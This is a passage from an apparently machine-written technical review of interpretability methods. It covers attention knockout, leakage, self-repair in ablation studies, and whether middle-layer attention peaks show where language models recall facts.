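Blocking attention to the subject before the softmax shifts the head's weight to other tokens, so the test compares the subject with whatever the head attends to instead. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the subject, "country" and the first token, whose vectors raise the logit of "France" by 5, 2 and 0 before weighting. The head normally adds 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6. If the block comes before the softmax, the weight on "country" rises to 0.75 and the head adds 1.5, a loss of 2.1. If the block comes after the softmax, that weight stays at 0.3 and the head adds 0.6, a loss of 3.0.

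Blocking attention to the subject before the softmax also increases attention to the other tokens, which confounds the effect of losing the subject with the effect of that increase. The problem grows with the share of attention a head gives the subject. If that share is 0.98, the block multiplies every other weight by 50. Blocking the first token has the same effect on a head that gives it 0.9 of its attention. All the other weights grow tenfold, and a head that was nearly inactive writes a large vector.

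He and colleagues block after the softmax to avoid this. But the remaining weights then add up to only 0.4, which never happens in normal operation. If many heads lose most of their output at once, the model may fail because the layer's total output is too small, even if the missing vectors contained nothing about France.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a third method, which lets a position attend only to the first token and to itself. The surplus attention goes where an idle head would normally put it, in order to keep the model in a reasonably normal state. To adapt this method to the subject, one could move the subject's 0.6 to the first token, which gives weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.7 in the example. If a peak appears in the same layers with all three methods, the handling of the leftover weight is unlikely to have caused it.

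It also helps to compare a knockout with a control. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how a model chooses between options that have names and descriptions, blocks connections in windows of four layers and compares the result with blocking other connections in the same layers. For subject attention, the natural control is to block attention to another phrase of the same length at the same distance.

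### Layers that are needed and layers that are enough

Knockout identifies layers that are necessary, but they may not be sufficient. He et al. tested for both in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, using their task of repeating a name from the prompt.

To test whether attention to the name was necessary, they removed it in windows of eight layers. Removing it in the first half of the model caused few or no errors, while removing it in most windows in the second half caused many. Errors were most frequent in two groups of layers, one just past the midpoint and one at the end. Between these groups, around layer 24, removing it caused almost no errors with four of the five wordings.

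The sufficiency test lets the model read the name in only one window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. It takes three runs. The first processes the prompt up to the start of the window and saves the vector at the name. The second replaces the name with a neutral token, inserts the saved vector at that position, and runs the layers of the window, so the prediction position can read the name only in those layers. The third, also without the name, takes the prediction position's vector from the end of the second run and completes the answer.

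No window in the first half of the model produced the right name. In the second half, success peaked around layer 20 with windows of 8 layers. With windows of 8 and 10, it fell sharply around layer 24, then partly recovered. With windows of 12, it was highest near the end. The two tests thus point to the same two groups, but the boundaries are approximate because a window of 8 layers covers more than a fifth of the model.

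Early layers seem to contribute indirectly. In another version with ten-layer windows, He and colleagues also let the layers outside the window attend to the name's position, which held only the neutral token for those layers. This should have interfered with the answer, but success generally rose, particularly for late windows. They infer that early attention to a position helps later layers extract information from it, even when the early layers receive the wrong content. Alternatively, switching off attention to one position in 26 layers may disturb the model, and the second version removes much of that disturbance.

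These results again concern copying, so they may not carry over to factual recall.

### Information that has already left the subject

Geva and colleagues found that the answer kept on average at least 40% of its probability even in the most damaging window. Some of that probability may come from the relation alone, because "is in the country of" already makes "France" plausible. Information about the subject may also have reached the prediction position by another route.

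If "country" attends to "Tower" in layer 8 and copies information from it, blocking attention from "of" to "Tower" in layers 15 to 23 doesn't remove that copy. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and give it as their reason for blocking several layers at once. Blocking a wider window of layers stops more of the information that would move within it, but doesn't remove information that leaked in earlier layers.

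How much information about the subject leaks into the words after it seems to depend on what those words are. He et al. stopped the prediction position from attending to the name but let the other words attend to it. Almost all answers were wrong, so those words didn't hold the name in a usable form. They then added a short description after each name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". Most answers were still wrong, but substantially more were correct, even though "a physicist" fits Newton equally well. Descriptions of someone else didn't help, and "a human" helped very little.

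A relation such as "plays the sport of" is closely associated with an athlete, so leakage may be common in prompts for factual recall. In one known case, a head in Pythia-6.9b picked up each player's sport from the relation tokens.

The words in between can also affect the output without storing anything. In the two wordings of the copying task where the model failed most, its attention to the name depended on other words having attended to the name earlier. Letting those words attend to the name in just two layers, such as 5 and 6, substantially raised the share of exact copies. Knocking out these connections would therefore seem to show that the words in between relay the name, even though the name itself would still travel directly.

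Leakage can be measured with three knockouts, each applied at all layers. The first stops the prediction position from attending to the subject, the second stops the tokens between them from attending to it, and the third does both. After the third, no information about the subject can reach the prediction position, so the remaining probability of "France" comes from the relation alone. This is the baseline for the other two knockouts. If the first leaves the probability well above the baseline, some information has reached the prediction position through the tokens in between.

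### Later layers that compensate

A model can also make up for a loss after it has occurred, most simply by attending to the subject again in a layer beyond the window. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, reports a possible example from Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. While the model processed a passage in one language, Mazaheri replaced the vector at the last position with one from a run on a passage in another language. Replacing it at layer 33 left no trace of the new language in layers 46 to 51. About half the effect survived when the replacement was made at layer 36, and nearly all of it when the replacement was made at layer 39 or later. Mazaheri favors the explanation that later layers read the original passage again, but the experiment doesn't rule out others, such as simple overwriting.

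Components left intact by an intervention can also change their outputs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. They replaced the attention output of one layer at the last position with outputs from 15 other prompts, then used direct logit attribution to measure how the contributions of later layers changed.

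In their examples, after an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more to the leading answer, and the late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. Removing an attention layer that directly adds 2 logits may therefore lower the answer's score by only 0.6 logits. This compensation also explains why direct logit attribution and ablation (removing a component) agreed poorly in most layers.

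The same effect appears when single heads are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the model partly compensates for losing many late heads, including some in the last layer. No attention or MLP sublayer comes after the last-layer heads, so only the final normalisation can compensate for them. It divides the residual stream by its length, so when one contribution disappears, the remaining ones grow.

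Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup mechanism activates when a component fails. They had four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carry slightly more than half of the verdict. Then they turned down the signal in those neurons step by step.

Ahmad and colleagues found that, within the range of signals that occur naturally, 68 of 81 later components responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 pushed against it. On this account, the 52 components oppose the signal all the time, and removing the signal also removes their opposition. The researchers had selected the 81 components for promoting or suppressing words like "true" and "false", so the shares may differ for other components.

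One could also apply their approach to subject attention by scaling it to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, rather than only blocking it, and plotting the answer's logit at each step. A straight line would be consistent with a constant counterweight. A curve that stays flat until the attention is nearly gone would suggest that the heads normally transmit more than is needed.

Removing one head at a time can miss heads that matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as backups for three heads that copy names. Ranking the model's heads by the effect of removing each one alone separated the eight from the others with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.94 when the researchers first removed the three name-copying heads and then ranked the rest by how much their importance grew.

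### Peaks that come from wide windows

Blocking several layers together reduces leakage and compensation, but it can distort the curve. Suppose heads in layers 18 and 22 both attend to the subject, and either layer alone is enough for the model to answer correctly. Blocking one layer at a time then has no effect. With windows of five layers, only the window centred on layer 20 covers both, so the curve peaks sharply at layer 20 even though no head there attends to the subject. With windows of nine layers, the peak widens into a plateau from layer 18 to layer 22.

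Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Wider windows produced larger drops, so the 60% figure applies only to a particular width. The two peaks came in a consistent order, except that blocking attention to the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no significant effect. Several layers may pass on the relation together, as the researchers suggest, or the model may recover from the loss of any one of them.

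Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of adjacent layers together with restoring each layer separately. In GPT-2 XL, they corrupted the subject and restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum of the single-layer effects. Restoring single layers gave a fairly weak peak at layer 15. They recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

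In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026), Guo, Mao and Guo found a clearer case in a different kind of model, LLaDA-8B, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text and can attend in both directions. They hid the subject and restored its internal states in windows of ten layers. Recovery of the answer peaked twice, in layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. When they tested one layer at a time, the late peak vanished. Only the attention sublayer of layer 0 had a sizeable effect, about 0.23 on a scale where 1 means full recovery, and no single MLP exceeded roughly 0.03. They call the late peak an artefact of stacking many small, redundant contributions.

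The same single-layer test would also have wrongly ruled out the early MLPs. Restoring MLPs 1 to 8 together recovered 0.781 of the effect, far more than the sum of eight contributions of 0.03. Comparing whole blocks distinguishes the two peaks. In a larger sample, restoring only the MLP outputs recovered 0.917 in the early block and 0.207 in the late one.

The late layers also matter. When Guo and colleagues restored the early MLP outputs but held the late ones at their corrupted values, recovery fell from 0.917 to 0.148. They conclude that the late layers pass on a fact that the early layers have retrieved. A layer can therefore be necessary for the answer even if the model doesn't retrieve the fact there.

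Both studies restored states at the subject, whereas knockout blocks attention from the prediction position, so their figures don't transfer directly, but the same precautions apply. Researchers should report the window width used for a knockout curve and include results for at least one narrower and one wider window. A peak that stays in place as the window shrinks is more trustworthy than one that spreads or splits.

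### One head, several heads or all of them

Knockout can also determine whether the head maximum or the head sum suits a given model, by showing how many heads the answer depends on. One can rank the heads by subject attention on half of the prompts, then use the other half to block attention to the subject in the top head alone, in the top two, four and eight, and in all heads. Blocking it in every head except the top one is also useful, because it shows whether that head is enough by itself.

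The table gives invented results for a window of several layers, as the drop in the logit difference between "France" and "Peru".

| Heads blocked | One head does the work | Many heads add up | One head has backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top head | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Top four | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| All heads | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All except the top head | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

The top head looks unimportant in both the second and third cases, so the first row alone can't distinguish them. The last row can, because a top head with backups still produces nearly the full answer when all the others are blocked. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a head can compensate only for heads in earlier layers, and a search for backups has to cover several layers.

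Comparing each measured drop with the head contributions from the undisturbed run shows how much the model has compensated for the intervention. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) made this comparison for retrieval heads, setting their entire output to zero. When ten such heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from changes in other heads and MLPs, excluding a set of heads that normally suppress copying. With twenty or more heads removed, these other components contributed at least twice as much to the recovery as the suppressing heads. As more heads are blocked, the measured effect may differ more from the sum of their contributions.

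Ranking by attention may miss heads that write a lot from a small weight, but testing every head of Qwen3 8B separately would take 1,152 runs per prompt. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, use gradients to estimate the effects without separate knockouts. In the notation used above, their estimate is

$$\Delta^{l,h} \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j \,(g_j - \bar{g})}{1 - \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j}$$

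where $g_j$ is the rate at which the answer's logit rises with the weight on token $j$, and $\bar{g}$ is the attention-weighted average of these rates over all tokens. The denominator accounts for the growth of the other weights when the block comes before the softmax. With the earlier figures of 5, 2 and 0, the average rate is 3.6 and the estimate is 0.6 × 1.4 / 0.4 = 2.1, the same as the exact loss.

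Wahba and colleagues designed the method for models that describe images. The number of heads it selects varies from word to word; for "sheep" in one caption, it selected 71 of 1,024. In knockout tests on six models, blocking the heads it chose affected the predicted word more than blocking those chosen by five other criteria. The estimate uses a logit read from the head's own layer, so it leaves out any compensation in later layers. The method is useful for choosing which heads to block, but researchers still have to run the knockout.

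Mazaheri reports a case in which one head appears to account for a layer's entire effect. The prompt contains a table that assigns letters to languages, then a passage, then a question about which letter belongs to the passage's language. The model is Qwen3.6-27B, in which only every fourth layer has standard attention, with 24 heads. Mazaheri replaced one component's output at the end of the prompt with its output when the passage was in another language, then measured how far the new language's name rose in a ranking of the whole vocabulary, read from a layer shortly afterwards. The results table shows the changes in percentile rank for layer 39, on a scale from 0 to 1.

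| Component replaced | Change in rank |
|---|---|
| Head 15 | +0.0194 |
| Head 13 | +0.0099 |
| Head 14 | +0.0093 |
| Head 16 | −0.0421 |
| Whole attention sublayer | +0.0193 |

Head 15 alone almost exactly reproduces the effect of the whole sublayer, which seems to favour the maximum, but the other heads are active too. Heads 13 and 14 each have about half of head 15's effect, and head 16 has an effect more than twice as large as head 15's in the opposite direction. The four effects add up to −0.0035, far from the effect of the sublayer. The comparison also rests on 60 examples and a single assignment of replacement passages.

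The match was measured on a readout from inside the model, and the results for the model's answers were different. In a test with 80 pairs of passages, replacing the full residual stream in layer 39 switched the answer to the letter for the new language in 29 pairs. Replacing the attention output did so in one pair, and replacing head 15 did so in none. The attention and head 15 replacements shifted the readout nearly as far as the full-stream replacement did, but they moved the answer scores less than a fifth as far. Setting head 15 to its average output lowered accuracy by 6 points, which could be due to chance. Comparisons of one head with all heads should therefore measure the effect on the final answer.

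On a second task, keeping track of objects that swap places, no head dominated. Head 15 had about a fifth of the full stream's effect, and the attention sublayer of layer 48 mattered about as much as that of layer 39. In the same model, the head maximum could describe layer 39 well on the first task but miss most of what that layer does on the second.

Mazaheri repeated the object task with four different assignments of replacement prompts. Between 15 and 23 of the 42 components had a statistically significant effect each time, but only 14 had one every time, and ten of the twelve unstable results were for individual heads. Knockout doesn't need replacement prompts, but its results could still depend on the sample of facts, so the choice of top head should be checked on several separate samples before anyone treats that head as the one that reads the subject.

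## What a middle-layer peak says about where a fact is recalled

Suppose a model's attention to the subject peaks in the middle layers on "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", and blocking it there makes "France" less likely. The heads in those layers pass on information that the answer depends on, but at least three accounts of recall are consistent with this result. Earlier layers may have already looked up the fact, so that the heads only have to move it. The heads may do part of the lookup themselves, by turning a vector representing the tower into one that makes "France" more likely. Or the model may build the answer from many partial contributions at many positions, so that recall has no single location.

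### Lookup before transfer

The best evidence that lookup comes first is from experiments on the processing at the last subject token ("Tower"), before the heads at "of" use it. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 of 48 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs alone at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs alone.

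Those 1.6 points concern attention from "Tower" to earlier tokens such as "Eiffel", not attention from "of" to the name. The low figure means that attention contributes little to the build-up at "Tower". The heads at "of" may still be important, and attention did matter more at the last token of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether a restored vector helps by itself or only because later MLPs process it. They restored the vector at the last subject token but held the MLPs at that position to the outputs they had produced for the corrupted name. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers then helped very little, while restoring it in higher layers helped about as much as before. The middle-layer MLPs therefore seem to add the information needed for the answer, after which the vector no longer depends on them. Freezing the attention sublayers instead produced no such transition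 between lower and higher layers.

From these results, they proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall the subject's properties, that the MLPs' outputs add up at the last subject token, and that attention in high layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. Popovič and Färber call a version of this account canonical. If the account is right, a peak in subject attention shows where the copying happens.

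To examine what the subject's vector contains, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They then measured the share that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words, and called this the attributes rate. For Joe Montana, the top tokens in layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The rate at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The embeddings account for only part of this, since even the highest-scoring token embedding in a name averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 XL.

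To find the source of the rest, Geva and colleagues zeroed either the MLP or the attention outputs at that position in ten consecutive layers. Zeroing the early MLP outputs cut the attributes rate in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This is the main evidence for subject enrichment, and it gives the early MLPs a larger role than causal tracing did. But the attributes rate counts any related word, so "iron" would count as much as "France" for the Eiffel Tower.

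Researchers at Google DeepMind traced how Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, looks up an athlete's sport and produces the answer. They used 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball or American football, for each of whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The six heads with the largest direct effect on the answer attended mostly to the last token of the athlete's name or, otherwise, to earlier positions in the prompt where attention rests by default. Head 20 of layer 16 had the largest role.

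Multiplying this head's value and output matrices by the unembedding vectors of the three sports gives a linear classifier made entirely from the model's weights. At the last token of the name in layer 16, the classifier identified the right sport for 98% of the athletes. It was right about 90% of the time in layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. After layer 1, when the model had gathered the tokens of the name but done little more with them, no linear classifier worked well. Accuracy fell only slightly when all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards were replaced with averages while the model processed the name.

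In this task, MLPs in layers 2 to 6 do most of the lookup, and the main head reads the result about ten layers later. Treating a peak at layer 16 as the place of lookup would therefore put it too late by almost a third of the model's layers. The task is narrow, though, with only three possible answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their filter may have kept some athletes whose sport the model guessed.

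Any plot of subject attention would also leave out part of the process, because that part happens at the name. Head 20 of layer 16 also operates at the last token of the name, where it attends to that token, and the other five important heads rely heavily on what it writes there.

*Relation Before Entity* (2026) also finds that information about the subject entity is available at the entity's own token from the earliest layers but begins to control the output only once it has reached the final token. By one threshold, it begins to do so 10 to 16 tested layers after the relation does, a gap of 31% to 44% of the network's depth.

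The MLP effects and the attention peak may also overlap. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) set MLP outputs to zero in a sliding window and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. The effect was largest in layers 12 to 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 20 to 26 of Mistral 7B and, more diffusely, 12 to 18 of Qwen2.5 7B. A single score per window can't show whether these MLPs matter at the subject, where they would look up the fact, or at the prediction position, where they would process the attention heads' output. A large effect isn't a sign of correct recall either, because unusually high values were more common for hallucinated tokens than for others.

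### Heads that do part of the lookup

When the heads attend to "Tower", its vector may favour dozens of related words, but only one correctly completes the prompt. Geva and colleagues attribute this selection to the heads. They compared the top token in each attention output at the prediction position with the model's final prediction, and called a match an extraction event. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of queries had at least one extraction event in the attention outputs, compared with 31.3% in the MLP outputs at the same position. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%.

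The heads do more than copy the top-ranked word in the subject's vector, since the answer's average rank there was only about 1,000th. A few very poor ranks can inflate this average, so the typical rank may be better.

Geva and colleagues also looked for facts in the heads' weights. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a table of how strongly each input token promotes each output token. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, meaning that the answer was among the top ten tokens it promoted. The mappings in GPT-2 XL involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequent ones held hundreds of mappings each. Repeating the search with mismatched answers would show how many matches arise by chance.

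In theory, attention could store facts without any help from MLPs. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start from a matrix that stores many facts as a sum. Each subject $x$ has a random vector $e_x$ of length 1, and its answer $f(x)$ has a vector $u_{f(x)}$. The matrix, and its product with the vector of one subject $s$, are

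$$W = \sum_x e_x^\top u_{f(x)}, \qquad e_s W = u_{f(s)} + \sum_{x \neq s} (e_s \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x)}$$

The product is the vector for the right answer plus interference from every other stored fact. Suppose the matrix stores the countries of the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and Machu Picchu, and the tower's vector has dot products of 0.1 and −0.05 with the other two subjects' vectors. The result is the vector for "France" plus 0.1 times the vector for "Italy" minus 0.05 times the vector for "Peru", so "France" has by far the largest weight. If the vectors have $d$ entries and every subject has a different answer, such a matrix can hold about $d^2$ facts, up to logarithmic factors.

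The value and output matrices of a head can serve as this kind of memory. Nichani and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP can answer every question in an artificial recall task if it has about as many attention parameters as there are facts, again up to logarithmic factors. If the transformer also has an MLP, the facts can be stored there instead. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives another single-layer construction without MLPs, in which one head attends to the subject and filters out attributes that don't belong to that subject.

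Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe a construction that stores facts in the subject's own vector. The vector has one block per relation, which encodes the answer for that relation. A small MLP selects the block for the relation in the prompt. In a version without an MLP, attention heads select the block, and the model needs one head per relation. Small trained models developed a similar structure. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded a new set of facts, the MLP selected the right answers without retraining, so it worked as a general selector rather than a store of particular facts.

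These proofs show why a peak in subject attention can't locate stored facts. In every attention-only construction, the prediction position has to attend to the subject to receive information about its identity. A head in any of them could give "Tower" a weight of 0.9 whether the fact is stored in the head's matrices or in the vector the head reads. The constructions are far simpler than a real language model, with one layer and a single token for each subject, so they show what is possible but don't establish what GPT-J does.

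Searching head weights for mappings leaves the same ambiguity. If the embedding of "Eiffel" already contains information about France, a head that converts any landmark's country into a country name would also rank "France" highly for "Eiffel". The head would appear to store that fact and hundreds of similar ones.

Two results suggest that conversion is the more common case. The classifier made from head 20 of layer 16 depends on earlier MLPs having processed the athlete's name, which it wouldn't if the head stored which name goes with which sport. And when Geva and colleagues gave the heads subject vectors from earlier layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Blocking attention to the subject altogether lowered it by 56%, so the heads seem to have extracted little from a barely processed name.

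Editing experiments support the same conclusion. When Meng and colleagues edited MLPs with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the model produced the new answer even though the heads' matrices were unchanged. This evidence is weaker because ROME searches for any MLP output that leads to that answer, including outputs that work in ways the model wouldn't normally use.

### Recall at many positions

Both accounts so far focus on facts about the subject, but the relation also contributes knowledge. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Also Knows*, repeated causal tracing with the relation corrupted instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a sublayer's output at the last relation token raised the answer's probability by an average of 2.23 points across layers, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. In GPT-J, the figures were 3.15 and 0.06.

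They also measured a version of the attributes rate for relations, using 200 possible answers for each. In GPT-2 XL, these answers' share of the top 50 tokens at the last relation token rose until layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Blocking the MLPs at that token lowered the share much more than blocking attention did. So possible answers, such as the names of countries, seem to accumulate at the last relation token ("of"), while facts about the Eiffel Tower accumulate at "Tower".

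In these prompts, however, the last relation token is also the position where the model predicts the answer. So restoring an output there is bound to have a large effect, and the top tokens have to become more like possible answers as the prediction forms. The results fit the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, but they don't show that the relation alone supplies "France".

In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) traced which features influenced the answer in two newer models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce an MLP's output with a small number of active features. On 1,000 CounterFact prompts, about half of the influential components were at the last prompt token, and more than 75% were at either that token or the last subject token. Across the layers there were two peaks, a shallow one that came mainly from the subject and a deeper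 one that came mainly from the last prompt token.

The two positions also had different kinds of features. The prompts "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is" and "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of" both call for "Dutch", and they activated the same features in layers 19 and 24. These features promoted the names of languages in general and were never active within the subject's name. Features at the last subject token were more specific to the fact. When Qwen3 8B's prompts were matched by shared features, a prompt matched its own paraphrase in 99.2% of cases using only features at the last subject token, and in 42.1% using all features.

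Liu, Zhong and colleagues interpret these two peaks as a lookup at the subject followed by a transfer. The peaks are compatible with that interpretation, but transcoders replace only MLPs, so the map omits the attention heads that connect the two positions. Plotting all three curves for the same prompts would show whether subject attention peaks between the two MLP peaks or at the deeper one.

Other studies find that a model can recall a fact without looking it up at the subject. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) finetunes a model on new facts, then uses the finetuned weights only at chosen token positions and the original weights elsewhere. Using the finetuned weights at the first entity's tokens and at the last token recovered nearly all of the finetuned performance. In some cases, using them at the last token alone was enough. The attention heads may then only have needed to carry the subject's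 identity to the last token, where the finetuned weights could supply the fact. If so, subject attention would peak before or during the lookup rather than after it.

Across four models, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* finds two routes for recalling facts that change over time. One passes through the last subject token, whose vector comes to represent the subject in the given year. In the other, the final position attends directly to the year, and MLPs at that position turn this information into a preference for the right answer. The contributions of the two routes add together, and most queries use both.

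There is therefore a strong case that recall is distributed, in the sense that several sites contribute to it. The case that all these sites do the same thing is weaker, because the subject and the end of the prompt supply different information. Subject attention is one connection between the two, so a sharp peak in it doesn't imply that recall as a whole is equally concentrated.

### An attention map as evidence of knowledge

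Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, interpret a middle-layer peak as a sign that the middle layers have already encoded conceptual knowledge. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts about the group or period of 50 chemical elements, such as "In the periodic table of elements, the group of Mg is", and averaged the attention from "is" over all the heads of each layer. This attention was concentrated on the element and the attribute in the middle layers and looked more even in later layers.

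The attention map alone can't show where the model recalls the fact. The heads would attend to "Mg" whether earlier layers had already retrieved its group, the heads themselves were extracting it, or later MLPs at "is" would retrieve it.

A stronger attention sink may explain why attention in the later layers looks even but has lower entropy. Entropy measures how widely attention is spread, and it is highest when attention is perfectly even. Lei and Cooper report that it was lower in the later layers, except the last one. With ten tokens, equal weights give an entropy of 2.30. If the first token gets 0.91 of the attention and the others get 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.50, even though attention is perfectly even across the other nine.

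Their main evidence comes from linear probes that predict an element's properties from the vector at the last token. The probes did well from the middle layers onwards, but the logit lens didn't rank a numerical answer among the top 50 tokens until much later. This suggests that information about the element has reached the last token by the middle layers, in a form that isn't yet a prediction of the next token. However, a probe might learn to recognise the 50 elements and memorise their values, unless all 11 wordings for an element were on the same side of the split between training and test data.

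Lei and Cooper provide stronger evidence from an intervention in Llama 3.1 70B. They replaced the vector at the last token in layer 20 of 80 with one computed from an element's place on a spiral representing the periodic table. The model's answer was within 2 of the right atomic number for 72% of the elements, compared with 10% and 20% for two scrambled arrangements. The later layers can evidently use such a vector, but the experiment doesn't show how the information normally reaches the last token. Blocking attention to the element in the middle layers and then repeating the probes would test that.

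### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Hase and colleagues found that edits worked no better at the layers where causal tracing had located the fact. At layer 6 of GPT-J, where ROME normally makes its edits, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Tracing also located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in the usual range of layers 4 to 9 generally worked.

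A ceiling effect may explain part of this. On average, ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When almost every edit succeeds, there is little variation for the tracing effect to predict. The choice of layer explained a large share of the variation, probably in large part because edits to the last layer did poorly. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases, and with GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

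They also made the editing task more like tracing. Instead of inserting a false answer, they erased the fact, strengthened it, or trained the model to give the right answer even when the subject was corrupted. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. The link was clearest when the subject was corrupted, as it is in tracing.

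Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. On this view, tracing shows which vectors carry information about a fact, but we have to edit the model to learn where a change is effective. They still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the last subject token. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle-layer MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, an edit would not have to be in the layer that held the original fact.

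Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, go further and question edits as evidence in general. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 heads and shifted their outputs to make the answers more truthful. This simple shift worked clearly better at the chosen heads than at random ones. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at a given set of heads. At the chosen 16, it worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough alone, and none of the five had done well in the probes.

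Truthfulness is a broad tendency and may behave differently from a single fact. Even so, an edit that succeeds almost anywhere can't confirm a location found by tracing. For the same reason, the lack of correlation in GPT-J doesn't prove that tracing was wrong.

The side effects of an edit may be more informative than its success. Liu and colleagues compared ROME, which edits at the last subject token, with their own method, RETS. RETS edits an MLP in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL at the last relation token and includes a constraint meant to protect other subjects. The table shows scores in percent, and higher is better.

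| Model | New answer | Paraphrases | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 XL | 21.0 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

All three edits install the new answer, but they have different side effects. Changing a footballer's citizenship with ROME often changes unrelated facts about him too. Without the constraint, an edit at the relation instead changes other people's citizenship. This is consistent with the vector at the subject representing a particular person and the vector at the end representing the kind of answer. These side effects don't show which weights held the original fact.

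### What the peak supports

A middle-layer peak in subject attention supports only the transfer sense of "where recall happens", and a knockout experiment is needed to confirm even that. The other three senses need different kinds of evidence.

| Sense | What the peak shows by itself | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the subject | Heads in these layers are in a position to move information | Knockout in the same layers, and the head contributions from the subject tokens |
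| Answer readable at the prediction position | Very little, since the heads may write something that later layers still have to convert | The logit lens at that position, with and without attention to the subject |
| Lookup at the subject | A rough latest layer, but only if the heads carry the fact and not just the subject's identity | Subject vectors from earlier layers as input to the heads |
| Storage in the weights | Nothing | New facts learned in one part of the model while the rest stays frozen |

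To test for lookup as the model processes the prompt, one could give the heads in the peak layers the vector at "Tower" from layer 1, then layer 2, and so on. If the vector from layer 8 restores the normal probability of "France" and later vectors don't raise it further, the lookup was complete by about layer 8, even if attention peaks at layer 18.

To test where a fact is stored, one could teach the model an invented landmark's country by training only the early MLPs. If the unchanged attention heads then output the right country, they can extract a fact that their own weights don't contain. If the model learns the fact only when the heads are trained too, the heads probably store part of it. Neither result would prove that the model stores the Eiffel Tower's country the same way, because it may recall facts learned in finetuning differently from facts learned in pretraining.

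## How the layer pattern differs between models, languages and tasks

Most of the evidence so far that attention transfers subject information in the middle layers comes from English prompts in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia. Later studies tested other model families, languages and kinds of prompt, and some of their results suggest that attention plays its main role in much earlier layers. The results conflict less once one checks which position is attending. Attention from "of" to "The Eiffel Tower" brings information to the prediction position, while attention from "Tower" to "Eiffel", within the name, helps to build the subject's vector. These two kinds of attention can peak in different layers of the same model.

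### Early attention in Qwen models

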